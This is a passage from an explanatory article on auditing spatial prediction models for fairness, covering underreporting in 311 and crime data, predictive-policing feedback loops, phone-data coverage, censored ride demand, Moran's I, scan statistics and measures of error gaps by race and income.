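An auditor who had only the reports would choose the first model, even though it is much worse at identifying where conditions are bad. The added accuracy came mostly from the inspections. Reports helped predict conditions for rodents but were almost uninformative for the other four types.

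For the same inspected conditions, reports were more likely in tracts that were denser, richer, better educated or whiter. Balachandar and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, found more reporting where more households rent, but Agostini and colleagues, who adjusted for several characteristics at once, found more where more households own their homes. The three studies cover different problems, and a reporting rate for floods may not apply to potholes. This matters because Balachandar and colleagues apply the average reporting pattern from the five inspected types to all the others.

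Camera images can also reveal problems that residents do not report. In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to look for flooding in 926,212 dashboard-camera images from a New York storm in September 2023. They combined its answers with a small number of human labels and a statistical model that shares information between adjacent tracts. They identified areas at high risk of flooding that 311 reports, flood sensors and the city's stormwater maps had missed. These areas are home to 113,738 people. Most of the cameras belonged to ride-hailing drivers, so coverage depends on where those drivers go. Half the tracts had at least 220 images, but about one in 20 had fewer than 50.

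### Crimes that victims do not report

Police records have the same gap. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studies its effect with a simulation based on Bogotá. A local survey of about 10,000 people asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

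The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's population and victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Both models resembled PredPol, a commercial system in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. Each day, each model chose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime as hot spots. Because the artificial crimes followed the kind of pattern the models assume, any large difference between the two models had to come from the missing reports.

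The model with complete data chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The other did not:

- In Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%), it chose on average only 20% of the true number.
- In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it chose 126% of the true number.
- A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% reported, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as a square in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

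A much simpler model, which used a moving average of past crimes in each square, produced similar disparities. A different algorithm trained on the same reports is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Akpinar and colleagues also divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district close to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares. Suppose a square has 100 crimes and each victim has a 13% chance of reporting. The police would receive about 13 reports, give or take three or four. Dividing by 0.13 gives an estimate of 100, give or take 26. With a reporting rate of 33%, it would be 100, give or take about 14. The correction restores the average but magnifies the random variation, so a system that picks the squares with the highest estimates will tend to pick those that were high by chance.

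The simulation does not show which racial groups would lose out in an American city, and the US research that Akpinar and colleagues review is mixed. In one study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. Neighbourhood disadvantage was associated with less reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults. The racial pattern in New York's 311 data may therefore not hold for crime.

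### Patrols that generate their own records

Police also discover crimes themselves, and what they discover depends on where they patrol. If a model is trained on these discoveries and police use its forecasts to decide where to patrol, the forecasts affect the data it is later trained on.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but past records happen to show 55 crimes in the first and 45 in the second. Each month, residents report 30 crimes in each neighbourhood, and the police send an extra patrol to the one with more recorded crimes, where it finds 20 that no one would have reported. After a year, the records show 655 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 405 in the second, so the first one's share has risen from 55% to 62%. If only the patrol's discoveries were added to the records, that share would reach 87% and keep rising towards 100%. With residents' reports included, a model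 that predicted 50 recorded crimes a month in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second would have residuals of zero throughout, even though the two have equal crime.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation, simulated this process with drug crime in Oakland. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) explains that if police find additional crime in the places the algorithm targets, the algorithm will increasingly suggest those places, even if the original data are representative.

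The loop occurs only if patrols find crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded, those crimes enter the model's data, and patrols do not deter so much crime that the records fall instead. Developers dispute these conditions. Akpinar and colleagues report that PredPol has said it does not use arrests or drug offences. Trials of deterrence have had mixed results. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. Officers there made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, which leaves very few arrests to feed back into a model. Leaving out crimes discovered by police breaks the loop, but the model then depends entirely on victims' reports, which were the source of the error in the Bogotá simulation.

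In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol with two versions of conventional hot-spot mapping, one based on the past month of crime and the other on a longer history. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance and three had 88%. The crimes that officers detected determined where they went the next day. Some runs also used a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports.

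PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. In five, it also had the smallest average difference in police presence between mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods. But PredPol's distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight, compared with three for hot-spot mapping with a long history. A short trial could therefore make PredPol look better than it is.

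The direction of the racial disparity depended on which crimes the simulation included. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but in most cases towards white neighbourhoods when it used all recorded crime.

The Baltimore simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes and applies the same reporting rate everywhere, so it tests the feedback loop but not the effect of unequal reporting. The Bogotá simulation varies the reporting rate by area but does not model the effect of patrols on the data. Real cities may have both problems, and neither study establishes whether one would worsen or offset the other.

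### People whose phones are not in the data

Models of movement often rely on location data from phone apps. For these data, the equivalent of a reporting rate is coverage, the share of real visits to a place that appear in the data. Researchers rarely know the coverage because few places count every visitor, let alone record each visitor's age and race.

*Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used voter records to test whether coverage varied with demographics in data from SafeGraph, a company that collected locations from about 47 million US devices. North Carolina's voter records include each person's age, race and precinct and whether they voted. The researchers matched 539,607 voters in the 2018 general election to 558 polling places and compared the number of voters with SafeGraph's count of visits. They found that the data were less likely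 to capture older and non-white voters.

SafeGraph had earlier judged its data to be well sampled. It estimated each device's home area from its night-time location, assigned the device that area's racial mix, and compared the national totals with the census. Coston and colleagues point out that a few unusual areas can distort a national total, for example if estimated home locations are wrong. They expect such errors to be substantial, because some small areas had four times as many devices as residents. SafeGraph also checked age and race separately. White Americans are older on average, so low coverage of older people reduces the white total and can hide part of a racial gap.

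The voter comparison is also limited to one state, one day and people who vote in person. Some visitors to a polling place may not have come to vote. If that happened more often at polling places with younger or whiter voters, coverage there would look higher than it was.

The finding matters for the 2025 audit of prediction accuracy by Kumar and colleagues, who treated the Texas phone users in the data as a random sample of their area's residents. If phone data under-represent some residents, the accuracy figures describe only the people in the data.

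### Rides taken and rides wanted

Trip records count the rides people took, which may be fewer than the rides they wanted. If 100 people want a ride and only 60 cars are available, the record shows 60 trips. Statisticians call such a figure censored because it gives only a minimum for the true demand.

If 60 trips are recorded and a model predicted 60, its residual is zero, even if more people wanted rides. If the operator then sends 60 cars, 60 trips will be recorded again, and the shortage will never appear as an error. The Chicago ride-hailing forecasts have this limitation because they use counts of trips that began.

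The share of demand missing from the record changes from hour to hour, so an average reporting rate can't correct for it. Suppose an area has 60 cars all day. In a quiet hour, 40 people want a ride and all of them get one, so the record is complete. In a busy hour, 100 people want a ride and the record contains only 60% of demand. Multiplying every count by the same average factor would overstate demand in quiet hours and understate it in busy ones. The missing share will also tend to be largest where service is poorest.

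Operators can estimate some of the missing demand from logs of requests that no driver accepted and of people who opened the app without requesting a ride. These logs still leave out anyone who has stopped trying. An analyst can also treat the trip count as a minimum whenever every car was busy, and estimate the rest from hours with spare cars. This requires assumptions about demand, such as that busy hours follow the same pattern as quieter ones. An experiment needs fewer assumptions. The operator could send extra cars to randomly chosen areas and measure how many more trips people take, although the better service may itself create some of those trips. Majumdar suggests short experiments of this general kind to break feedback loops in spatial data.

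### What equal residuals leave open

Two groups of neighbourhoods can have equal residuals but different true errors. The gap in true error is the gap in residuals plus the gap in unrecorded events, and an audit of residuals measures only the first. Fairness measures based on incomplete records have the same weakness. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of how to prioritise New York complaints, adjusts its equity measure for the number of complaints and notes that the measure therefore reflects differences in reporting.

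Even without outside evidence, an auditor can calculate how large a difference in reporting would reverse the result. Suppose a model predicts 110 floods in Black neighbourhoods and 100 in white ones, and residents report 100 in each. The model appears to over-predict in Black neighbourhoods and to be exact in white ones. But if residents of white neighbourhoods report only 80% of floods, 125 occurred there and the forecast was 20% too low. If the reporting rate in Black neighbourhoods were about 73%, the forecast there would also be 20% too low, and at any lower rate the shortfall would be larger. The 24% difference in reporting that Agostini and colleagues estimated would put the rate in Black neighbourhoods at about 65%, which is low enough to reverse the audit's conclusion.

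To measure the true level, auditors need evidence that does not depend on the same reporting process. Inspections can provide it if the city schedules them independently of complaints and inspectors apply the same standard everywhere. Surveys can reach victims who never contacted the police, but they need a representative sample and accurate answers. Comparing similar places gives weaker evidence. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for places whose crime records differ from those of comparable areas, and cautions that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. Home valuation has a milder version of the problem, because sale prices are a noisy measure of market value.

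The evidence must also be detailed enough to compare neighbourhoods. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers around 95,000 households, but its published reporting rates are for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, not for neighbourhoods. Bogotá's survey gives district figures, but the samples may be small. If its 10,000 respondents were spread evenly across districts, Usaquén's reporting rate of 13% would be based on about 95 victims, and its margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points either way.

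That uncertainty carries over to the corrected counts. In the blocked drains example, suppose a survey estimated the reporting rates as 50% and 80%, each with a margin of error of ten percentage points. The 50 reports would then represent between 83 and 125 real incidents, and the 80 reports between 89 and 114. The survey would show that the raw counts were misleading, but not which neighbourhood had more blocked drains.

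## Measuring whether errors cluster on the map

If the records are reliable enough to compare neighbourhoods, an auditor can map the residuals and test whether similar ones are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. The test is necessary because even random errors form patches on a map.

### Moran's I

The usual test statistic is Moran's I, which compares each place's residual with those of its neighbours:

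I = (n / S₀) × (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ) / (Σᵢ zᵢ²)

- n is the number of places.
- zᵢ is the residual in place i minus the average residual across the city.
- wᵢⱼ is the spatial weight between places i and j. In the simplest version, it is 1 if they are neighbours and 0 if they are not. A place is not its own neighbour.
- S₀ is the sum of all the weights.

The product zᵢzⱼ is positive if two neighbours' residuals are both above the average or both below it, and negative if they are on opposite sides. Moran's I is the average of these products over all pairs of neighbours, divided by the variance of the residuals.

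Suppose a city is a four-by-four grid of squares. The model under-predicts by 1 in all eight eastern squares (a residual of +1) and over-predicts by 1 in all eight western ones (−1). If squares are neighbours when they share a side, there are 24 neighbouring pairs. In 20 of them the residuals match and the product is +1. In the four pairs that straddle the middle of the city, the product is −1. The formula counts each pair twice, once from each side, so the products add up to 2 × (20 − 4) = 32 and S₀ is 48. The squared residuals add up to 16, which gives

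I = (16 / 48) × (32 / 16) = 0.67

If the residuals alternated like the colours of a chessboard, all 24 pairs would differ and I would be −1. If the residuals were scattered at random, I would average −1/(n − 1), which is −0.07 here and close to zero in a city with many places. Whether the errors in this city also follow race or income depends on who lives in each half.

Moran's I does not measure how large the errors are. Multiplying every residual by 100 leaves it at 0.67. Adding 50 to every residual also leaves it unchanged, even though the model would then under-predict everywhere. Moran's I can even rise when the average error falls. In the Boston house-price example in *Intro to geospatial machine learning, Part 2*, adding neighbourhood features cut the average error by 42% but raised Moran's I from 0.13 to 0.20.

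Moran's I can also miss neighbourhoods where the errors are large but vary in sign. Suppose the residuals in the grid city alternate in a chessboard pattern, between +20 and −20 in the east and between +2 and −2 in the west. Moran's I is −0.87 for the residuals but 0.67 for their absolute values. An auditor should therefore calculate it for both.

### The permutation test

To find out whether a value of Moran's I could have arisen by chance, the analyst compares it with the values from shuffled maps:

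1. Keep the places and their spatial weights fixed.
2. Shuffle the residuals at random among the places.
3. Calculate Moran's I for the shuffled map.
4. Repeat many times, typically 999.
5. Count the shuffled maps with a value at least as high as the real one. If there are m of them out of R, the p-value is (m + 1)/(R + 1).

Shuffling moves the residuals around the map without changing their values, so the test measures only their arrangement. There are 12,870 ways to arrange eight residuals of +1 and eight of −1 on the grid. Only the four that split the city into east and west halves or north and south halves have a Moran's I as high as 0.67, so the probability of getting such a high value by chance is about 0.0003. A test with 999 shuffles would usually find none of these four and give a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with that many shuffles.

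A very small Moran's I can be statistically significant if there are enough places. r-spatial's *Measures of Spatial Autocorrelation*, a chapter of an online textbook, assigns random numbers to 2,495 Polish municipalities and Warsaw boroughs, then adds a slight trend from west to east. Moran's I is only 0.043, but the p-value is 0.0002. A Moran's I of 0.043 would be unremarkable across Chicago's 77 community areas, where random arrangements of income produce values that typically vary by about 0.07, compared with 0.012 in the Polish example. A small but significant value may reflect a weak pattern across the whole city or a strong one in a small part of it.

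Clustering often means that the model lacks a feature that varies by area. If all the homes in one district have a pool worth $10,000 and the model has no information about pools, it will tend to under-predict their prices by that amount. In the Polish example, Moran's I falls to −0.005 once the model includes the trend.

But Moran's I cannot show whether a feature is missing, or which one. *Moran's I*, a section of another online textbook, explains that different processes can produce the same pattern. Neighbouring places may influence each other, as when sellers copy nearby asking prices, or they may have similar characteristics. Residuals can also cluster because the model fits the wrong curve to a feature it already includes, or because its predictions are compressed towards the mean. The analyst can add a plausible feature, refit the model and check whether the clustering on the test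 data weakens.

### Finding the clusters

Moran's I gives one number for the whole city. In *Local Indicators of Spatial Association* (1995), the geographer Luc Anselin splits it into a separate value for each place, called local Moran's I:

Iᵢ = (zᵢ / m₂) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ

Here m₂ is the average squared deviation, Σzᵢ²/n. Analysts often scale the weights so that each place's weights add up to 1, which turns the sum into the average deviation among its neighbours. With these weights, the squares in the grid city's outermost columns score 1, because every neighbour matches. The squares along the dividing line score 0.50 in the middle two rows and 0.33 in the top and bottom rows. The average over all 16 squares is 0.71, which is the city-wide Moran's I.

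A high local value can indicate a cluster of residuals above the city's average or a cluster below it, so the analyst also has to look at the residuals themselves. Maps usually label these clusters "high-high" and "low-low". If the model under-predicts by 50 on average, a low-low cluster may contain places where it under-predicts by 30.

The permutation test for a single place keeps that place's residual fixed and shuffles the rest. Because the analyst runs one test for each place, some can appear significant by chance. PySAL's *Local Spatial Autocorrelation with Moran’s I_i* gives the example of a city with 140 neighbourhoods. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven of them would appear significant even if the residuals were random.

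There are two common remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 places each test must reach 0.0005 instead of 0.05. Anselin warns that this may be too strict and leave few significant places, if any. The false discovery rate method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the places it flags. The choice makes a large difference in r-spatial's analysis of turnout in the 2015 Polish presidential election, which uses a threshold of 0.005:

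| Correction | Significant places out of 2,495 |
|---|---|
| None | 385 |
| False discovery rate | 149 |
| Bonferroni | 38 |

About 12 places would pass the uncorrected test by chance. Strict corrections also require many more shuffles, because a test with R shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/(R + 1). When r-spatial calculated the p-values directly from the ranks in 9,999 shuffles, no place passed the Bonferroni test.

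Errors can cluster locally even when the city-wide value is near zero. Anselin cites a study of sudden infant deaths in North Carolina that found no statewide clustering but several significant clusters of counties.

### Scanning for the most unusual region

Local Moran's I covers only a place and its immediate neighbours. A scan statistic searches many regions of different sizes for the one where results differ most from those everywhere else. Epidemiologists use it to find clusters of disease. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to audit algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions or predictions.

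Suppose there are N people, K of whom receive a favourable outcome, and a region contains n people and k favourable outcomes. If the algorithm treats every location alike, one rate, r = K/N, applies everywhere, and the likelihood of the observed outcomes is

L₀ = r^K × (1 − r)^(N−K)

The alternative has one rate inside the region, a = k/n, and another outside it, b = (K − k)/(N − n):

L₁ = a^k × (1 − a)^(n−k) × b^(K−k) × (1 − b)^(N−n−K+k)

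The audit calculates L₁/L₀ for every candidate region and keeps the highest ratio. It then simulates many sets of outcomes in which everyone has the same chance, r, and records the highest ratio in each. If the real ratio is higher than almost all the simulated ones, the p-value is low and the audit rejects the assumption of equal treatment. The test accounts for the number of regions searched because each simulation searches the same regions and keeps the highest ratio.

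The ratio also accounts for sample size. Sacharidis and colleagues examined 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, 62% of which were approved. An earlier method, which looked for areas with extreme approval rates, highlighted a part of Iowa where none of the five applications was approved. By chance alone, that would happen in about 0.8% (0.38⁵) of places with five applications. The scan instead singled out an area of northern California where 84% of almost 8,000 applications were approved.

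The researchers also audited a model that classified crimes in Los Angeles as serious or not. It correctly identified 58% of serious crimes across the city, but only 51% of the almost 3,000 in an area of Hollywood.

A scan works with the exact location of each person or event, so the auditor does not have to choose one set of boundaries. The candidate regions can overlap and vary in size. In one version of the mortgage audit, Sacharidis and colleagues searched 2,000 squares, with sides roughly 10 to 200 kilometres long, and found 700 with significantly unusual approval rates. Many of these overlapped, and the researchers reduced them to 28 separate regions.

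The auditor still has to choose the candidate regions. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, point out that Sacharidis and colleagues offer no guidance on how fine the regions should be and did not measure how reliably their method finds unfair ones. Saxena and colleagues object that the audit accounts for location but not protected characteristics such as race.

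#### From yes-or-no outcomes to numerical errors

A forecast of prices or ride demand produces numerical residuals, so there is no rate of favourable outcomes to compare. Kulldorff, Huang and Konty (2009), in *A scan statistic for continuous data based on the normal probability model*, compare averages instead. The logarithm of their likelihood ratio simplifies to

(N / 2) × ln(σ² / σ_z²)

where σ² is the variance of all the values around a single average, and σ_z² is the variance when the region and the rest of the city each have their own average. The region with the highest ratio is the one whose separate average explains the most variation. Applied to residuals, this finds areas where the model predicts too high or too low. Applied to absolute residuals, it finds areas where the errors are larger or smaller than elsewhere.

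Kulldorff and colleagues tested the method on the weights of 108,924 babies born in New York in 2004. The scan found 61 zip codes in eastern Brooklyn and southern Queens where babies were 60 grams lighter on average than in the rest of the city. Giving that area its own average reduced the variance by only 0.23%, from 297,250 to 296,564. But with so many births, the log ratio was 125.8 and the p-value was 0.001. Babies in one Staten Island zip code were also 60 grams lighter, but there were only 617 of them and the p-value was 0.90.

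To calculate p-values, Kulldorff and colleagues shuffle the values among the locations. This keeps the rate of false alarms correct even if the values are not normally distributed. The scan can still miss real clusters when a few values are extreme, as often happens with house prices. Jung and Cho (2015), in *A nonparametric spatial scan statistic for continuous data*, replace the values with their ranks. In one simulation with strongly skewed data, their version detected the cluster 83% of the time, while the scan based on the normal distribution detected it 45% of the time. With normally distributed data, the figures were 72% and 70%.

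In hourly forecasts, errors in consecutive hours in the same square are often related, so thousands of hourly residuals provide less evidence than thousands of independent ones would. The auditor can first average the residuals for each square and then shuffle the averages.

The edges of a detected region are also uncertain. In Kulldorff and colleagues' main simulation, the scan found a significant cluster 66% of the time. On average, the region it identified contained 70% of the births in the true cluster, and 26% of the births in that region did not belong to the cluster. Comparing residents inside and outside such a region would therefore put some people in the wrong group.

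#### When clustering is legitimate

These tests all compare the map with one that has no spatial pattern. That comparison is too strict if some of the clustering has an acceptable cause, as it may. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated decisions about people in cities where they knew whether the system was fair. An audit that was supposed to flag 5% of fair systems flagged 15.9% when it made no allowance for legitimate clustering. Using a threshold from another city raised the figure to as much as 21.0%. Calibrating the test separately for each city lowered it to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then detected only 22.4% of unfair systems.

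Jafta and colleagues recommend that auditors decide how much regional variation is legitimate before looking at the outcomes. If they allow too little, the test will flag harmless patterns as unfair, and if they allow too much, it will miss real disparities that follow the same geography. More data cannot settle how much to allow, because that is a judgement about what is fair.

Forecasts have the same problem. A football match can increase ride demand in several adjacent squares, and a model with no information about fixtures will under-predict in all of them. That cluster should disappear from residuals averaged over several months, unless the stadium is often in use.

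### Weights, unit size and boundaries

Moran's I depends on the spatial weights as well as the residuals. If squares in the grid city that touch only at a corner also count as neighbours, there are 42 neighbouring pairs, of which 32 match and ten differ, and Moran's I falls from 0.67 to 0.52.

A lower value of Moran's I can be stronger evidence of clustering. For income per person in Chicago's 77 community areas, *Moran's I* reports a value of 0.601 when areas that touch are neighbours and 0.472 when each area's neighbours are the eight nearest. The second value is stronger evidence because it is 9.46 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled maps, compared with 8.82 for the first. To compare maps, analysts should use the same weights for each or compare these standardised scores.

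The modifiable areal unit problem affects Moran's I too. Merging areas can hide a local error, but it can also make a broad one easier to detect. Suppose each square's residual combines a broad regional error of +1 or −1 with independent noise that has a variance of 4, so the regional error accounts for 20% of the variance between squares. If the analyst merges the squares into districts of four, each within one region, the noise partly cancels out. Its variance falls to 1, and the regional error's share rises to 50%. In simulations, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that the effect of merging areas on Moran's I depended heavily on how clustered the data were initially.

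Boundaries can remove a disparity even when the number and size of the units stay the same. The grid city could have four districts of four squares each in either of these ways:

| Shape of the districts | Average residual in each district |
|---|---|
| Two-by-two blocks | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Rows running from west to east | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With the blocks, the district averages show that the model under-predicts in the east and over-predicts in the west. Each row, however, contains two squares from each half, so the errors cancel out in its average even though the model is still wrong by 1 in every square. A city or company that wanted to conceal the problem could choose the rows, and an auditor who received only district averages could not detect it.

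Lettich and colleagues give a similar example with 52 people, 28 of whom receive an unfavourable decision. In one small area, 90% of decisions are unfavourable. When the map is divided in half, the rate in the half containing this area is 57%, close to the overall 54%. Dividing the map into four strips reveals the problem only if the strips run in one of the two directions. Lettich and colleagues therefore recommend shifting the grid's position as well as changing the size of its cells.

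*B-Fair* (2026), the method used in Jafta and colleagues' audits, estimates an area's demographic makeup as a continuous surface and compares individuals directly, without using zones.

### Random and spatially blocked test sets

The residuals on the map also depend on which records the modeller set aside for testing. A random split puts some homes from each neighbourhood in the training set and others in the test set. A spatially blocked split holds out whole neighbourhoods, so the model is tested on areas that were not in its training data.

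Suppose the prices of homes with the same features vary with a standard deviation of $100,000 between neighbourhoods and $60,000 within them. With a random split and plenty of sales, the model can learn each neighbourhood's price level, so its typical error is about $60,000 and the residuals show little clustering. With a blocked split, it cannot learn the price levels of the neighbourhoods it is tested on, and the typical error rises to √(100,000² + 60,000²), or about $117,000. Differences between neighbourhoods then account for 74% of the variance in the residuals, so large clusters appear on the map.

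The better test resembles how people will use the model. A random split is reasonable if the city has recent sales in every neighbourhood it plans to assess, although testing on later sales would be more realistic. A blocked split is more informative if the model will value homes in areas with few or no recorded sales. Those areas contribute few test records to a random split, which can hide the model's poor performance there.

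The blocks need to be large enough, or far enough from the training data, that the model cannot rely on homes just across the boundary. The São Paulo income study left a three-kilometre gap for this reason. But blocks can make the test harder than the real task. *Intro to geospatial machine learning, Part 2* warns that a model trained on eight low-income neighbourhoods would perform poorly in a ninth, wealthy one. If the model will always have some data from wealthy areas, that result overstates its error.

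The auditor can hold out each neighbourhood in turn to get a blocked residual for every home in the data, then calculate Moran's I for these residuals and for those from a random split. If only the blocked residuals cluster, the model depends on local records to correct for features it lacks, and its errors are likely to grow where those records are sparse.

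## Measuring whether errors follow race and income

Moran's I and scan statistics use only the residuals and their locations, so they can show where a model predicts poorly but not who lives there. To find out whether errors follow race or income, an auditor has to compare each neighbourhood's residual with the makeup of its population.

### Four ways to measure a gap

Suppose a model predicts ride demand in four neighbourhoods with equal populations:

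| Neighbourhood | Black share of residents | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 |
| B | 45% | +10 |
| C | 55% | +10 |
| D | 95% | +20 |

**Gap in mean residual.** The auditor splits the neighbourhoods into two groups and subtracts one group's average residual from the other's. With a cutoff of 50%, the majority-Black neighbourhoods average +15 and the others +5, a gap of 10. Lowering the cutoff to 40% raises the gap to 13.3. Any cutoff near the middle separates neighbourhoods that are almost alike, such as B and C.

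The auditor can avoid the cutoff by weighting each neighbourhood's residual by the number of people from a group who live there. If bᵢ is the number of Black residents in neighbourhood i and rᵢ is the residual there, the average residual for Black residents is Σbᵢrᵢ / Σbᵢ. Here it is 14.5, compared with 5.5 for everyone else, a gap of 9.

**Gap in absolute or percentage error.** The gap in mean absolute error (MAE) is also 10 in this example, because no residual is negative. If the residual in D alternated between +20 and −20 from hour to hour, the gap in mean residual would disappear, but the gap in MAE would stay at 10. Using percentage error can reverse which group has the larger error if one group lives in neighbourhoods with lower demand, where errors are usually smaller in number of rides but larger as a share of demand.

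**Correlation with population share.** The correlation between the Black share and the residual is 0.99. It would still be 0.99 if every residual were a hundredth of the size, so the correlation can be high even when the errors are tiny. Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. If the residuals were −10, +20 and −10 in neighbourhoods that were 10%, 50% and 90% Black, the correlation would be zero, even though the model under-predicts by 20 in the mixed neighbourhood.

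**Regression on composition.** The auditor fits the equation

residual = a + b × (Black share) + remaining error

The slope, b, is 22 in this example, so the residual rises by about 2.2 rides for every ten percentage points. Unlike a correlation, the slope shows the size of the difference. But it can miss the same curved patterns, and a few extreme neighbourhoods can change it a lot.

Plotting the residuals helps check all four measures. *Predicting the Past* plots the error for each test property in Cincinnati against its tract's income, racial makeup and housing characteristics, and reports no systematic pattern. Such a plot would reveal a curved relationship that a correlation misses. But if the points are widely scattered, a reader could easily overlook a modest difference between the group averages, so the plot does not replace the measures.

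### What a race coefficient means after adding controls

Auditors often add income or housing variables to the regression. Suppose a model under-predicts by 10 in every low-income neighbourhood and is exact everywhere else. Eight of the ten majority-Black neighbourhoods have low incomes, as do two of the ten others.

| | Low-income | Higher-income | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-Black | 8 neighbourhoods, +10 | 2 neighbourhoods, 0 | +8 |
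| Other | 2 neighbourhoods, +10 | 8 neighbourhoods, 0 | +2 |

A regression on race alone gives a coefficient of 6. If the auditor adds income, the race coefficient falls to zero, because the model makes the same error in Black neighbourhoods as in other neighbourhoods with the same income. The average under-prediction in Black neighbourhoods is still four times as large, so the second regression helps to explain the gap but does not show that it is absent.

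The same thing can happen with housing. If a model undervalues old houses and Black neighbourhoods have more of them, controlling for house age will shrink the race coefficient, but the model will still undervalue those houses.

Controls are more necessary in studies of decisions than in studies of residuals. A bank may approve fewer loans for one group because fewer of its applicants can repay, so a raw difference in approvals is hard to interpret. A residual is already the difference between the prediction and what happened, so an auditor does not need controls to allow for real differences in demand or price.

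Even for decisions, controlling for every available variable can hide discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias occurs when a regression leaves out a relevant factor, such as a borrower's payment history, and wrongly attributes its effect to race. Included-variable bias occurs when the regression controls for a factor that is itself part of the discrimination.

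Their main example of included-variable bias is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Controlling for diplomas would have reduced the measured racial disparity, even though the diploma requirement caused it. Similarly, an analysis of redlining that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

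Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for an estimate of the factor that could justify the decision. They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The disparity was substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for everything in the data.

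Health researchers face a similar choice. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that the meaning of a race coefficient depends on the causal role of socioeconomic position. If socioeconomic position is a confounder, a separate factor that happens to be related to race, the coefficient is the effect of race with that factor removed. If it is a mediator, one of the ways racism affects health, the coefficient covers only the effects that do not pass through it. The review cites an argument that adjusting for adult circumstances can remove too much, because a racially stratified society helps determine them.

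An auditor of a prediction model can first report the gap without controls to show who bears the errors. The auditor can then add controls one at a time to see which missing feature would be most likely to reduce the gap.

### Clustering without a gap, and a gap without clustering

Clustered errors and a gap between groups can each occur without the other. Suppose one group lives in the northern half of the four-by-four grid city from the previous section, and another lives in the southern half. The model under-predicts by 1 in half the squares and over-predicts by 1 in the rest.

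| Where the model under-predicts | Where the first group lives | Moran's I of residuals | Gap in mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | North | 0.67 | 0 |
| North | North | 0.67 | 2 |
| Alternate squares | North | −1 | 0 |
| Alternate squares | The same alternate squares | −1 | 2 |

With east-west errors, each group has four squares at +1 and four at −1, so both averages are zero. North-south errors are equally clustered, but one group has all the under-predictions and the other has all the over-predictions, so the gap between their averages is 2. On the chessboard, no two neighbouring squares have the same error, yet the gap is also 2 if one group lives on all the squares where the model under-predicts.

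The formulas show why. Let Aᵢ be 1 if neighbourhood i belongs to the first group and 0 if it does not, and let Ãᵢ be Aᵢ minus its average. With n₁ neighbourhoods in the first group and n₀ in the second,

gap = (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) × Σ Ãᵢ rᵢ

This formula contains no spatial weights, so rearranging the neighbourhoods on the map while keeping each one's residents and residual the same would change Moran's I but not the gap.

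Spatial clustering in the residuals and error gaps between groups are still related in real cities. If a group lives in clusters, a difference in the model's errors between groups adds a clustered component to the residuals. Suppose group membership accounts for 10% of the variance in the residuals, the group map has a Moran's I of 0.8 and the rest of the error is scattered at random. The residuals would then have a Moran's I of about 0.08. Many other patterns could produce the same value, including some with no error gap between groups.

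#### A claimed lower bound in Atlanta

A report on crime prediction in Atlanta claims that clustering guarantees a minimum gap. An AI research system wrote it, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, include it in an appendix to their description of the system. They describe the bound as proven. It states that

gap² ≥ (I × S₀/n) × κ × Var(r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)² / C

Here, I is the Moran's I of the residuals, κ is the Moran's I of the group map, S₀ is the sum of the spatial weights, n is the number of tracts, and C is a positive constant calculated from the weights. If this were true, a model with clustered errors in a segregated city could never treat both groups equally.

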